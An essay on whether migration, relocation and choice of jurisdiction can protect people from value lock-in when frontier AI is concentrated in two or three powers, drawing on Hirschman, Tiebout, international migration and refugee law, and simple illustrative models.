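# Leaving as a safeguard: migration, relocation and choice of jurisdiction in a world of few AI powers

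## What does it mean to rely on exit when there are few AI powers?

In political economy, exit means leaving a state, firm or supplier for another out of dissatisfaction. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), contrasts exit with voice, which means staying and trying to change things through complaint, protest or voting. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps a dissatisfied member from leaving at once. Peter Levine, in *Albert O. Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty* (2013), writes that loyalty is what makes people speak up when they could leave instead.

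The value of exit depends on how many places there are to go, and advanced AI may reduce that number. An AI pole is a state or bloc that others depend on because it controls frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) and the chips, data centres and firms behind it. At the end of 2026 the usual candidates are the United States and China. American companies design most of the chips that train the leading models, and the big American cloud companies keep most of their AI data centres in the United States. China has the strongest developers outside the United States, a very large home market and a chip industry that its government is building up so that it can do without American supplies. The European Union is wealthy enough to be a third pole, but for now it is more of a customer, because its governments and firms rent much of their computing from American companies.

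Exit is supposed to guard against value lock-in, in which one set of values governs for a very long time and nobody can correct it any more. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses lock-in at length in *What We Owe the Future*. According to Reason's review of the book, *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, his examples include a world government and a dominant artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most of the mental work people do) that carries out a fixed set of rules. The post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* reproduces his reason for expecting AI to make lock-in possible. Software can be copied with high fidelity, and a copy can outlast the machine it ran on, so an AGI agent is potentially immortal. If he is right, a ruler who hands his values to such agents no longer depends on successors who may think differently.

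One of MacAskill's remedies is "fairly free migration", which would let people leave unattractive societies for more attractive ones. This assumes that there are a number of societies to choose from. Charles Tiebout's model, the best-known economic model of choosing a government by moving, makes the same assumption. If two governments set the terms for everybody else, it is much less clear what options emigrants would have.

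### Refuge, pressure and preservation

People who recommend exit as a protection tend to conflate several claims. The most modest, refuge, is that exit protects the person who leaves. A more ambitious claim, pressure, is that a government that has lost people or money behaves better to keep the rest. Another, preservation, is that exit keeps other values alive somewhere, so that later generations could still adopt them.

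The French statesman Turgot made the first two claims together in a letter of 1778, which Hirschman (1978) quotes in *Exit, Voice, and the State*. Turgot welcomed America as an asylum for the oppressed of all nations and predicted that easy escape would "oblige the European Governments to be just and enlightened". Hirschman pointed out that Turgot was treating a state that loses citizens like a firm that loses customers. That is a large assumption, because a government, unlike a firm without customers, can survive the loss and may find it easier to rule once its critics have left.

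Hirschman's own life shows that leaving can work very well as refuge and still fail as pressure. A Berliner of Jewish descent, he left Germany in 1933 and eventually, as strategy+business' *Exit strategies* recounts, got from France to the United States, where he served in wartime intelligence and later taught at Harvard, Yale and Columbia. His leaving put no pressure on the Nazi government, which had no wish to keep people like him and did not become milder when they went. Whether it worked as preservation is harder to judge. The books he wrote in America count for something, but it took a war before such books could circulate freely in Germany again.

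Exit can also put pressure on rulers without giving anyone refuge. According to Hirschman, Montesquieu and Adam Smith both thought that movable wealth restrained arbitrary rule and taxation because the rich could send it abroad. The owners themselves need not leave. This pressure does not necessarily favour good government, and Hirschman added that capital flight in his own day tended to make needed reforms harder.

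### Five conditions

Written out as an argument, the case for relying on exit has five premises.

1. A person may leave.
2. Some other state admits that person.
3. The person is safe there and can make a living.
4. The destination differs in whatever made the person want to leave.
5. The government left behind loses something it values.

Refuge requires every condition on the list except the loss, while pressure requires all of them. The threat of departure alone can put pressure on a government, but a threat that nobody could carry out will not work for long, so permission, admission, safety and difference still have to hold. Preservation depends less on how many people leave than on how long their refuge lasts. A few thousand emigrants might be enough to keep a religion or a political tradition going, provided that the place that shelters them stays different for as long as the lock-in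 lasts elsewhere.

Exit works only if every premise holds, so it can be unlikely to work even when each premise looks solid. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise holds with probability 0.8 given the ones before it. Refuge, which needs four premises, then succeeds with probability 0.8⁴, about 0.41, and pressure, which needs five, with probability 0.8⁵, about 0.33.

Having few AI poles matters most for the requirement that the destination be different. A world with two poles would still contain nearly two hundred states, and plenty of them might take a given emigrant. But if most of those states ran their policing, schooling and news on AI from one of two suppliers, moving among them might not change the thing the emigrant minded. Suppose that any given country would admit a particular applicant with probability 0.1, independently of the others. With twenty countries that differ in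 the relevant way, the chance that at least one admits the applicant is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. With two such countries it is 0.19. (Both figures are probably too high, because governments tend to tighten their borders at the same time and for the same reasons.)

There are two reasons to be less pessimistic about exit. First, a country can buy a pole's chips and models and still keep its own courts, schools and rules about what people may publish. Dependence leads to conformity only if the pole uses it to demand conformity, or if the models carry values that their users cannot change. The future value of exit probably depends most on how far control of AI brings control of law and daily life. If it does not bring much, exit should keep much of its present value. Second, rival poles have a motive to take in each other's dissidents, both for what the newcomers know and because their arrival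 embarrasses the pole they left.

Rivalry between AI powers makes emigrants less safe, though. Hirschman came under suspicion in the United States during the McCarthy era, the period of anti-communist investigations around 1950, but he had a third country to go to, and spent some years in Colombia as an economic adviser. An emigrant from one AI power to the other would be an obvious suspect in any later spy scare, and might have no third country independent of both.

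How much a government loses when people leave depends on what it wanted from them. If it wanted their work and taxes, and machines come to supply most of both, departures will hurt it less than they used to.

### A right to leave without a right to enter

International law gives people much stronger rights to leave a country than to enter another. Article 13 of the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948) sets out a right to leave any country, including one's own, and to return to one's own. The Declaration is not a treaty. The treaty version is in Article 12 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), which binds the states that have ratified it. Of the two likely poles, the United States has ratified the Covenant, while China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

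The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27* (1999) explains the scope of the right to leave. The Committee is the body of experts that monitors the Covenant, and its general comments are authoritative readings of the treaty but not law in themselves. On the Committee's reading, the right covers permanent emigration as well as travel, and a person needs no particular reason for going. Since international travel normally requires a passport, the right includes getting one. A state may restrict departure only by a law with precise criteria, and only if it has to do so for the sake of national security, public order, health, morals or other people's rights. It must also choose the least intrusive measure that would achieve that purpose.

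In an example that applies directly to people who work on AI, the Committee says a state may not stop someone from leaving "merely on the ground that he or she is the holder of 'State secrets'". The word "merely" means a government could still try to show that a particular person's departure would do specific damage. But a blanket travel ban on everyone who has worked in a national laboratory would be hard to justify under this reading.

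States' practice is much worse. The UN Human Rights Committee found states charging far more for passports than they cost to issue, delaying applicants unreasonably, demanding a supporting statement from an employer, and refusing applicants on the ground that they harm the country's good name. Some applicants had lost their jobs or had their children expelled from school.

Article 4 of the Covenant also lets a state suspend many of its obligations when a public emergency "threatens the life of the nation", but only to the extent that the situation strictly requires. The article lists the rights that a state may not suspend even then, including the right to life and freedom from torture, and the right to leave is not among them. A government could therefore try to justify restricting departures by describing a race for advanced AI as such an emergency, although it would have to explain why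 national survival required keeping its own citizens in.

The UN Human Rights Committee counts the choice of destination as part of the right to leave, but its discussion of foreigners facing expulsion adds that the chosen state has to agree. The Committee's *General Comment 15* (1986) says that the Covenant gives foreigners no right to enter or live in a state's territory, and that it is in principle for that state to decide whom it admits. There are narrow exceptions where a refusal would involve discrimination, inhuman treatment or disrespect for family life. A state that admits a foreigner may attach conditions about residence and employment. Once inside, the foreigner has the Covenant's general protections, including a fair hearing, freedom of opinion and the freedom to leave again.

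A person can therefore have the right to leave a country but have nowhere to go. Every government could comply with Article 12, and the person could still be stuck at home because every other country could refuse to admit them. The Refugee Law Reader, a teaching collection, lists this mismatch among the main debates in its field.

Refugee law fills part of the gap. Article 14 of the Universal Declaration gives everyone the right to "seek" and "enjoy" asylum from persecution, but does not oblige any particular state to grant it. The binding rules are in the 1951 Refugee Convention, which appears with its 1967 Protocol in *Convention and Protocol Relating to the Status of Refugees*, published by the UN's refugee agency, UNHCR. The Convention defines a refugee as a person outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons of race, religion, nationality, political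 opinion or membership of a particular social group, and who for that reason cannot or will not rely on that country's protection.

Article 33 forbids a state to expel or return a refugee, "in any manner whatsoever", to a territory where the refugee's life or freedom would be in danger on one of those grounds. Lawyers call this rule non-refoulement, from the French word for driving back. Under Article 31, a state may not punish refugees for entering illegally if they come directly from the danger, report to the authorities without delay and show good cause. States that join the Convention may opt out of some of its provisions but, according to UNHCR, not the definition of a refugee or the ban on return.

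These rules protect fewer people from lock-in than one might hope. The definition of a refugee covers only people who are already outside their country, so it excludes those who cannot get out. It also requires a fear of persecution. Suppose a society's AI systems hold one set of values in place permanently, and its government treats everyone decently as long as nothing changes. A citizen who finds this intolerable may have an excellent reason to leave, but is not a refugee. The ban on return also leaves a state free to deny refugees permanent residence or send them to another safe country.

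A refugee also cannot claim the benefit of Article 33 if there are reasonable grounds for regarding them as a danger to the host country's security. A nervous government might apply this exception to a scientist who had worked on the rival pole's AI programme. The scientist could still rely on the Covenant's ban on torture and inhuman treatment, which has no security exception and which states cannot suspend even in an emergency, but that ban covers only the gravest kinds of harm.

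### What else can move

Firms can leave too, but they have less legal protection than people do because the right in Article 12 belongs to human beings. An AI developer that wants to leave has to take its money, trained models and access to chips as well as its staff. A government can let the employees go while using export controls and financial restrictions to hold on to the rest.

A country cannot relocate, but it can exit as a customer by changing its supplier of chips, cloud services or models, much like the shopper who switches brands in Hirschman's original account. The obstacle is the switching cost, which is everything a customer loses or pays in making the change beyond the price of the new product. A country that does switch can protect its whole population at once, and it deprives its old supplier of far more revenue than any emigrant could. If there are only two suppliers, however,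 it may just exchange one dependence for another.

Information has the strongest legal protection, at least on paper. Article 19 of the Declaration and Article 19 of the Covenant both protect the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". This covers both sender and receiver, whereas an emigrant has a right to leave one country but no matching right to enter another. States may still restrict the flow of information where necessary for national security or public order. Sending an idea abroad does not rescue its author or deprive the author's government of tax revenue. It may do more for preservation than any single emigrant, because texts and open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters can be downloaded and run on one's own machines, can exist in many places at once. Preserving a way of life, and not only a record of it, still requires people who live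 under a government that lets them practise it.

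## Can people sort themselves among only two or three jurisdictions?

The economic case for choosing a government by moving began as a response to the problem of paying for public goods. The economist Paul Samuelson defined a public good as one that a person can enjoy without leaving less of it for anybody else. Street lighting roughly fits this definition. If a government taxes residents according to what they say the lighting is worth to them, a sensible resident will name a low figure and enjoy the light at the neighbours' expense. Samuelson and Richard Musgrave, another public finance theorist, concluded that no market could determine how much of such goods to provide.

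Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) accepted that conclusion for national spending but disputed it for local spending. Suppose there are many towns, each with a fixed package of taxes and services. A family that cares about schools moves to a town with good schools and high taxes, while a retired couple picks a cheaper town with a golf course. By moving or staying put, they reveal preferences they would have hidden from a tax collector. Economists call this Tiebout sorting. It works even if towns don't respond to anybody's wishes, because the towns whose packages suit enough people fill up.

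According to Fischel (2006), in *The Tiebout Model at Fifty*, Musgrave recalled that Tiebout first suggested the idea jokingly in Musgrave's graduate seminar. Samuelson later dismissed it as unrealistic. It does need strong assumptions, and Tiebout listed seven.

1. People can move freely, and they go wherever best suits their preferences, which do not change.
2. They know how taxes and spending differ between communities, and act on it.
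3. There are many communities to choose from.
4. Jobs do not tie anyone to a place, because everyone lives on dividends (an assumption that AI might make less fanciful).
5. What one community does neither helps nor harms another.
6. For each package of services there is a best size of community, at which the cost per resident is lowest. Something in fixed supply, such as the length of the town beach, stops the community from simply doubling.
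7. Communities below their best size try to attract newcomers, those above it try to shed residents, and the rest try to stay as they are.

Tiebout acknowledged that much depends on the third assumption. The more communities there are, and the more they vary, the closer people come to getting what they want. He thought his argument applied "with less force" to American states than to towns, and he did not extend it to countries. He also pointed out that moving costs make the result worse, since people have to pay them to register a preference.

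A world with two or three AI poles violates the third assumption outright, and moving between poles is expensive even for people the other side will admit. Most of the assumptions are matters of degree, though, which leaves open how much people can still sort themselves when they have very few places to go.

### How well two or three places can fit

Imagine that people disagree about a single question, such as how much the state should tax and provide, and that their ideal answers are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. If n jurisdictions place themselves as conveniently as possible, each serves a stretch of length 1/n from its midpoint, and the average distance between a person's ideal and the nearest jurisdiction is 1/(4n). (This example and the next are illustrations, not estimates.)

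| Jurisdictions | Average distance | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The average distance between people and their jurisdictions is twenty-five times as large with two jurisdictions as with fifty. But moving from a single world government to two jurisdictions cuts that distance by 0.125, as much as all further additions together could. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, as it does in one version of the model in Rhode and Strumpf (2001), *Assessing the Importance of Tiebout Sorting*, the second jurisdiction removes three quarters of the dissatisfaction.

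This result requires the two jurisdictions to stand at 0.25 and 0.75. If they stand at the two extremes, or both in the middle, the average distance is 0.25, the same as with one jurisdiction in the middle. Rival powers choose their policies for reasons that have little to do with emigrants' convenience, so there is no particular reason to expect them to be well placed.

Real jurisdictions also differ on many issues at once, and a migrant has to accept all of a jurisdiction's positions together. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no issues, each person's views on them are as random as coin flips, and two poles take opposite sides on everything. A single pole would match a person on five issues on average. With a choice of two, the better one matches about 6.2. About a quarter of people agree with each pole on exactly five issues and gain nothing from the choice. Only one person in 512 finds a pole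 that matches on all ten, whereas 1,024 jurisdictions could give everybody an exact match. The gain from choice is smaller when the poles agree on some issues. If they agree on six and differ on four, the better one matches only 5.75 on average.

Averages of this kind weight all issues equally, which understates how well two poles can serve some people. Someone who cares about one thing above all, such as being allowed to practise a religion, needs only one pole that permits it, and one of two opposite poles will. But among people with two indispensable issues, only half find both in the same place, and only a quarter of those with three find all of them.

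Bundling limits people's choices even where there are thousands of communities. Thomas Nechyba, in a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Land Policies and Their Outcomes* (2007), reports research showing that American cities contain few mostly black neighbourhoods with good local services. A black family that wants good schools therefore usually has to live among mostly white neighbours. The research attributes half of the observed racial difference in access to local amenities to this kind of sorting.

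### What a government can take before anyone leaves

A bad fit is a misfortune, but a government might also exploit its residents on purpose. How far could it go? In the model by Rhode and Strumpf, a person moves only when the gain exceeds the cost of moving. Let *a* be what life in the home pole is worth to a resident, *b* what life in the rival pole is worth, and *s* the switching cost. If the home government takes an amount *t*, the resident stays as long as *a* − *t* is at least *b* − *s*. The most it can take is therefore

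*t* = *s* + (*a* − *b*),

the switching cost plus the home pole's advantage over its rival. If moving would cost a resident the equivalent of $50,000, and the home pole is worth $20,000 more to that resident than the other, the government can take $70,000 before the resident has any reason to go. The loss could equally be one of liberty or privacy that the resident would pay $70,000 to avoid.

With fifty similar jurisdictions, there is nearly always another one about as good, so the advantage shrinks towards zero and only the switching cost is left. With two poles, both the advantage and the switching cost can be large. If the rival becomes harsher, so that life there is worth $10,000 less, the home government can take another $10,000 without losing anyone. The two governments could therefore end up treating their residents worse without any agreement between them.

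Making it easier to move would not end exploitation, because some of what people own cannot move with them. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, argues in *Absurdities of the Tiebout Model* that if competition between towns worked perfectly, no town could redistribute anything. Childless residents would move to towns without schools rather than pay for other people's children. But American towns finance schools with property taxes that don't depend on how many children the taxpayer has. David Friedman, another economist, told Caplan that the prediction fails because land cannot move. When a government overtaxes, people leave and land prices fall until the cheaper land makes up for the tax and people stop leaving.

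Suppose a house is worth $300,000 and the government imposes a useless tax on it of $5,000 a year, which everybody expects to last forever. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the future payments are worth $100,000 today, so a buyer will now offer only $200,000. The owner is $100,000 poorer whether he stays and pays the tax or sells at the lower price. The buyer is no worse off, because the lower price makes up for the tax. The town may stay full, in which case migration figures alone would not show the owner's loss.

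Caplan's *Standing Tiebout on His Head* (2001) had formally modeled this, showing that landowners cannot escape property taxes even when moving is free. He concluded that elections, though imperfect, are the only real check on local governments. Powell's *Competition and Monopoly Power in Local Government* (2004) extended the result to most other taxes on property owners.

In 1981, Dennis Epple and Allan Zelenitz asked whether competition among many jurisdictions would make politics unnecessary. According to Nechyba's chapter, they found that more competition limits how much local rulers can take for themselves, but that rulers can still take something even when there are very many communities. This is again because land is fixed, so rulers can take part of its value without losing their residents. Having fifty poles instead of two would therefore help, but people would still need voting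 and courts.

The argument has a limit, because a ruler cannot tax away more land value than there is, and people who own nothing immobile can escape entirely if moving is free. But moving between AI poles is far from free, and people who leave can lose more than land, since a professional licence or a pension claim may be worthless in the new jurisdiction.

The entry of new competitors also disciplines firms in an ordinary market. Nechyba's chapter describes a debate that shows why this matters for towns. In 1969 Wallace Oates found that houses cost more where local services were better and less where taxes were higher, and took this as evidence that people choose towns as Tiebout had said. Five years later Matthew Edel and Elliott Sclar replied that if people pay extra to live in a well-run town, someone should found another like it, and the premium should disappear. Nechyba thinks both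 sides were right, because people do choose among towns but the supply of towns is too rigid for their choices to have full effect. The supply of AI poles is much more rigid, since founding one takes chips, data centres and a state able to protect them.

Epple and Nechyba reach a compatible conclusion in *Fiscal Decentralization* from the theory of clubs, which are groups that share a facility and charge for membership. Competition among clubs is efficient as long as each club is small relative to the whole economy, and a power that governs hundreds of millions of people is not.

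Another objection to Tiebout is that most people know very little about what their own local government does, let alone others. *Establishing The Micro Foundations of a Macro Theory* (Teske, Schneider and colleagues, 1993) starts from the puzzle that areas with many local governments seem to supply services more efficiently, even though surveys find widespread ignorance among the citizens who supposedly make them compete. One answer is that a market does not need every customer to be well informed. If a minority of customers compare prices and leave when a shop charges too much, that can be enough to keep its prices fair for everyone. Fischel adds that people who have already decided to move can find out about local services with almost no effort.

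A few residents who are ready to leave can protect everyone, but only if they are unusually valuable to the government. Suppose that 100 residents pay $10,000 in tax altogether, and that five of them are informed and would leave if taxes rose. If those five pay $2,000 of the total, a 10 per cent tax rise loses their $2,000 and raises only $800 more from the other 95, so the government is better off leaving taxes alone. If the five pay only their proportional $500, the rise loses $500 and raises $950, so the government goes ahead.

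They also have to receive the same treatment as everybody else. If the government can identify the five and exempt them, it collects the extra $800 and nobody leaves. I think this is the weakest point in applying the reply to AI poles, because a government can often tell who has offers from abroad and give those people better terms. Movers may also want different things from everybody else. Competing for AI engineers by offering low taxes and large laboratories does not make a pole freer for anyone else.

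### Evidence from American towns and counties

People respond to local conditions when the move is short. In *Do People Vote with Their Feet*, Banzhaf and Walsh (2008) divided urban California into 25,166 circles half a mile across and compared population changes in them from 1990 to 2000 with the air pollution that factories reported to a federal register of toxic releases. They also compared circles within the same school district or postal area, to avoid mistaking a local slump for a reaction to pollution.

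When Banzhaf and Walsh counted every circle equally, those that had polluting sites at the start lost 10 to 16 per cent of their population relative to the others, and those whose polluters closed or moved away gained 5 to 7 per cent. When they gave populous circles more weight, the loss shrank to roughly 3 to 5 per cent and the gain to roughly 3 per cent. The evidence about newly arrived polluters is weaker, and in most of the weighted comparisons their effect is indistinguishable from zero.

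The long-run record looks worse for Tiebout. Rhode and Strumpf reasoned that if people chose communities mainly for their public services, easier moving should have made communities more different from one another. Moving did become easier as the journey from New York to Chicago shortened from two days in 1857 to under three hours in 1999, and the price of a long-distance telephone call fell by more than 99 per cent. But American communities became more alike. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of education spending per head across counties fell from 0.66 in 1890 to 0.25 in 1992. County differences in presidential voting also shrank.

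Rhode and Strumpf cite a large housing survey in which only 5 per cent of households that had moved in the previous year gave public services, including schools, as the main reason. About half named work, family or friends. They conclude that the wish for better public services matters but has not been the main influence on where Americans live.

Bayer and McMillan (2011), in *Tiebout Sorting and Neighborhood Stratification*, find the opposite in simulations, where lower commuting costs make neighbourhoods more segregated by race and education. Both findings can be true, because the simulations hold people's preferences fixed when commuting costs change, whereas nearly everything changed over the century. Easier movement can encourage sorting while other forces make places more alike, and over that century the other forces were stronger.

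The Californian study shows that people sort themselves when moving is easy. A family could escape a factory's fumes by moving a mile, without changing its jobs, language or citizenship. Banzhaf and Walsh expect most responses to occur within metropolitan areas, because people have work and family ties there. Someone leaving one AI pole for another would have to give up nearly all of those ties.

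The difference between two suburbs' school budgets matters far less than the difference between living with censorship and living without it. People can gain far more by moving between powers than between suburbs, but they may also have to give up far more. We therefore cannot use studies of local moves to estimate how many people would go. These studies do suggest that many would stay under a government they somewhat disliked, and that cheap flights alone would not turn two great powers into a functioning market for governments.

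### Dangers that cross borders

Tiebout's fifth assumption rules out spillovers between communities, and he knew it was false. A town benefits when its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease, and suffers when the neighbour neglects policing. Tiebout thought some form of joint government might be necessary where such effects were serious.

Spillovers are a much greater problem for advanced AI. A person can leave a state that uses AI to watch its citizens and be free of the watching, provided the new state does not do the same. But no one can emigrate from a catastrophe that reaches every country. If one pole loses control of a dangerous system, or starts a war that becomes general, people in the other pole are exposed too. (Distance might still help in a limited war.)

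Suppose, for illustration, that each of two poles has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster that reaches everyone. Residents of both then face an annual risk of 1 − 0.99², or about 2 per cent. If one pole becomes more careful and cuts its chance to 0.1 per cent, the total falls to about 1.1 per cent for residents of both, so moving to the more careful pole doesn't make anyone safer from such a disaster.

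This undermines the theory's proposed solution to Samuelson's problem. Someone who would give half their income for safer AI has no reason to show it by moving. If caution is expensive, a self-interested migrant may even prefer the careless pole, where incomes are higher and the risk is the same. Nechyba's chapter describes the equivalent problem with local environmental programmes, which governments tend to keep too small because they count only the benefits at home. Competition for residents doesn't correct this and might make it worse. Reducing a shared danger requires agreement between the poles, or pressure on the careless one from people with influence over it.

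### Variety inside a pole

Two poles can offer more than two ways of living, because each can contain many states, provinces and cities with their own laws, and people usually find it easier to move among these than to emigrate. The ten-issue example shows how much this could help. Suppose each pole's central government decides five of the issues and leaves the other five to its provinces. Thirty-two provinces are enough to offer every combination of the five local issues. A person who can move among the provinces but never leave the pole then gets a match on all five local issues and, on average, half of the central ones, for an average of 7.5 out of ten. A free choice between two uniform poles gives an average of 6.2, and having both kinds of choice gives about 8.4.

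So a federation could restore much of what is lost when the number of powers falls, without depending on a foreign government to admit anyone. Local freedom varies widely. Epple and Nechyba summarise figures for 48 large countries, in which the central government accounted for a little over 45 per cent of government consumption in developed countries, nearly 70 per cent in Latin America, and almost all of it in the Middle East and North Africa. They warn that spending can be a poor guide to who is in control. In China, for example, local governments do much of the spending, but the Communist Party chooses their leaders.

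Local variety can also shrink over time, as it has in American school spending. Fischel points to lawsuits that shifted school funding to the state level and to a growing federal role in education. These can explain only part of the trend, because most of Rhode and Strumpf's measures of local variety fell fastest in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

The more serious difficulty is that a central government can safely leave only some decisions to its provinces. It can leave them local taxes, land use, much of schooling and policing, and perhaps the rules on how public offices may use AI. It tends to keep decisions that strongly affect people outside a province, often for good reasons. These include defence, border control, access to chips and the safety rules for the most capable models, and they are also the decisions most likely to determine whether one set of values becomes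 permanent.

Provinces could still soften the effect if they were free to choose or adapt the AI models their institutions use. Without that freedom, they would be like countries that share one AI supplier, and moving between them might make little important difference.

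## Does the chance to leave strengthen or weaken protest?

Residents in Tiebout's model respond to a town they dislike by moving, never by complaining to the council. Hirschman thought economists relied too heavily on this response and forgot that people can also stay and object. He accused political scientists of the reverse. His *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* is mostly about how leaving and objecting affect each other.

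He starts with a firm whose product has got worse. Some customers leave, which warns the managers that something is wrong, and the lost revenue gives them a reason to fix it. Other customers have to be slower to react, so that the firm has the time and money to recover. If everybody left at the first sign of trouble, the firm would go bankrupt before it could fix the product, and if nobody left, the managers might never notice the problem.

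Managers can learn what is wrong from a complaint, but not from a departure. The customers who would complain most effectively are often the first to leave, because they care a great deal about quality, notice a decline early and will pay more to escape it. When a public school gets worse, the parents who care most about standards may move their children to private schools, though they would have fought hardest to improve the public one.

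Hirschman had seen something similar in Nigeria, where the state railway was losing freight to trucks. The treasury covered the railway's losses, so the managers had little to fear from losing customers. The shippers who would have complained the most had already switched to trucks. A government is in the same position if its income depends very little on the people who leave.

Yet Hirschman also thought that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could leave. The chance to leave can therefore make protest less likely but more effective. Loyalty gives people time to protest before they leave.

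In his 1978 essay, Hirschman considered societies that people can leave with almost no difficulty. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss described how, among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, families who thought a chief too demanding joined another band. The ease of leaving kept chiefs weak and conflicts small, but it also gave people little reason to develop politics. Hirschman concluded that a state cannot exist where leaving is almost effortless and citizens routinely do it.

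### Rivals who exchange their critics

Hirschman's book briefly discusses competition as a form of collusion. Suppose a few firms sell products with the same fault. A dissatisfied customer tries another firm, finds the same fault and moves on again. Each firm loses customers to its rivals but gains about as many from them, so its revenue doesn't fall and it has no reason to improve. The firms benefit from this competition without having to agree on anything. Their customers spend their energy looking for a better product that doesn't exist. If there were only one firm, they might get together and force it to fix the fault.

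Two AI poles could exchange dissidents in the same way. If each has 1,000 active critics and 100 from each move to the other, neither pole's population or tax revenue changes. But if the newcomers say nothing, the number of active critics in the two poles falls from 2,000 to 1,800. Hirschman noted that immigrants tend to be fairly quiet at first, and he thought that mass migration had reduced protest in Europe and America taken together, not only in the countries that people left.

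Collusion in Hirschman's original sense requires both poles to have the same fault. If one pole censors the press and the other persecutes a religion, a journalist and a believer who change places may both be much better off. The exchange gives them refuge, but neither government has lost anything on balance, so neither is under pressure to change. A government would face more pressure if it lost more people than it gained, or if its emigrants took valuable skills to a rival.

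The loss of critics might even help the people who stay. Hirschman conjectured that a government whose most militant opponents have emigrated may think it safe to give everyone else more rights, including the vote. He recognised, however, that the departure of dissenters strengthens an authoritarian government in the short run.

### Money that can leave

The eighteenth-century writers Hirschman discusses had a more favourable view of exit because they were thinking mainly of wealth. A king could seize land fairly easily, but a merchant could send a fortune abroad without leaving a trace by using a bill of exchange, a written order for payment that could be cashed in another city. Montesquieu argued that sudden seizures had therefore stopped working and that rulers had to govern more wisely than they might have wished. The Scottish economist Sir James Steuart thought a ruler now needed skill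 as well as force.

Adam Smith applied the idea to taxation. Capital, unlike land, is easy to hide and move, and an owner who resents the tax inspector's questions can take it to another country. Governments that taxed capital had therefore settled for very rough estimates of it. Smith added that when capital leaves, the work it paid for stops, so a bad tax also hurts people who have no capital to move. David Hume was less enthusiastic about mobile wealth, at least in the case of public debt. He complained that the holders of this debt had no real connection with the state and could enjoy their income anywhere in the world.

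Hirschman thought capital flight could hold up reform, because capital flees from good policies as well as bad ones. The rich may send their money abroad because a government has seized property without cause, or because it has proposed a modest tax on their privileges. Either way the government comes under pressure, but that pressure obviously benefits people other than the rich only in the first case.

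Hirschman also thought the largest and most powerful countries face much less capital flight, because owners of capital feel they have nowhere else to go. He expected these owners to turn to voice, trying to influence public opinion and policy and developing an ideology in defence of capitalism. They would also make concessions to show the system could reform itself. He thought Victorian Britain and the twentieth-century United States fitted this pattern. In poorer countries at the edge of the world economy, where capital could leave more easily, he saw weaker support for capitalism and greater obstacles to reform. He acknowledged that the theory did not explain an important group of small countries.

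If this is right, the very rich in an AI pole would spend more on politics as their alternatives abroad dwindled. That might not help other people, because a small, rich group can organise easily and may drown them out.

Small countries have more to fear from exit, and Hirschman asked how they could keep their people without stopping them from leaving. A country might offer something its citizens could not easily find elsewhere, such as equality, a long record of peace or respect for human rights. If countries specialised in different things, and citizens were loyal enough to value their own country's speciality most, few people would leave even if they were free to. Hirschman said this solution was perhaps "too beautiful to be real". It could fail because one or two countries may be ahead in wealth, power and education at once, or because a dominant country may persuade people elsewhere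 to judge their own governments by its standards. Both objections would be stronger in a world with two AI powers.

### When a government gives way

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) uses a simple game to set out exactly when a threat to leave makes a government listen, which Hirschman never did. The game begins after a government has taken something from a citizen, and the players move in order.

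1. The citizen leaves, protests or stays silent. (Clark and colleagues call staying silent "loyalty".)
2. If she protests, the government gives back what it took or ignores her.
3. If it ignores her, she leaves or stays.

Clark and colleagues set the value of what the government took at 1. *E* is what leaving is worth to the citizen, compared with staying and accepting the loss. *L* is what her staying is worth to the government, and *c* is what she loses by protesting.

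Suppose, for example, that the government has taken $10,000 from an engineer. Leaving would make her $3,000 better off than staying and accepting the loss, and protesting would cost her $2,000. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, first for a government that values her staying at $15,000 and then for one that values it at $6,000.

| Outcome | Engineer | Government, if her staying is worth 15 | Government, if her staying is worth 6 |
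|---|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| She stays silent | 0 | 25 | 16 |
| She protests and gets the money back | 8 | 15 | 6 |
| She protests, gets nothing and leaves | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| She protests, gets nothing and stays | −2 | 25 | 16 |

The game is easiest to solve from the end. If the government ignores the engineer's protest, she will leave, because leaving gives her 1 and staying gives her −2. A government that values her staying at $15,000 therefore gets 15 if it returns the money and 10 if it loses her, so it returns the money. The engineer can work this out in advance, so she protests and ends up with 8.

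Now suppose that her staying is worth only $6,000 to the government. It would get $6,000 by returning the money and $10,000 by ignoring her, so it would ignore her. She therefore leaves at once rather than pay for a protest that will fail.

The threat to leave also has to be credible. Suppose the government again values her staying at $15,000, but leaving would now make her $4,000 worse off. If she protests and the government ignores her, she will still stay, because she would lose $2,000 by staying and $6,000 by leaving. The government therefore gets $25,000 by ignoring her and only $15,000 by giving way. She foresees this and stays silent, however angry she is.

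The government gives way only if the citizen would leave (*E* > 0) and the government values her staying more than what it took (*L* > 1). The second condition is most at risk if AI makes citizens' work less valuable to the state. Even when both conditions hold, she may not protest. If leaving were worth $9,000 to the engineer, she would go at once, because even a successful protest would give her only $8,000. This is Hirschman's worry that the best customers leave first.

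Clark and colleagues then add an earlier move in which the government decides whether to take anything. A government that depends on a citizen who can credibly leave takes nothing, because it would have to either return the money after an unpleasant protest or lose her. The people with the most influence may therefore never need to protest. Clark and colleagues mention the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family who reportedly controlled 40 per cent of the country's stock market in the late 1990s and whose motto means "To be, not to be seen".

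Silence is therefore hard to interpret. It could mean that people are content, that the government already does what they want, or that they are furious but have no credible threat. A quiet population also doesn't show that a government could manage without its people. Clark and colleagues point to East Germany, whose government seemed secure but turned out to need its citizens in 1989. In the basic game, nobody protests in vain, because everyone knows everyone else's payoffs. If citizens are unsure how much the government needs them, some will protest and find that it doesn't need them.

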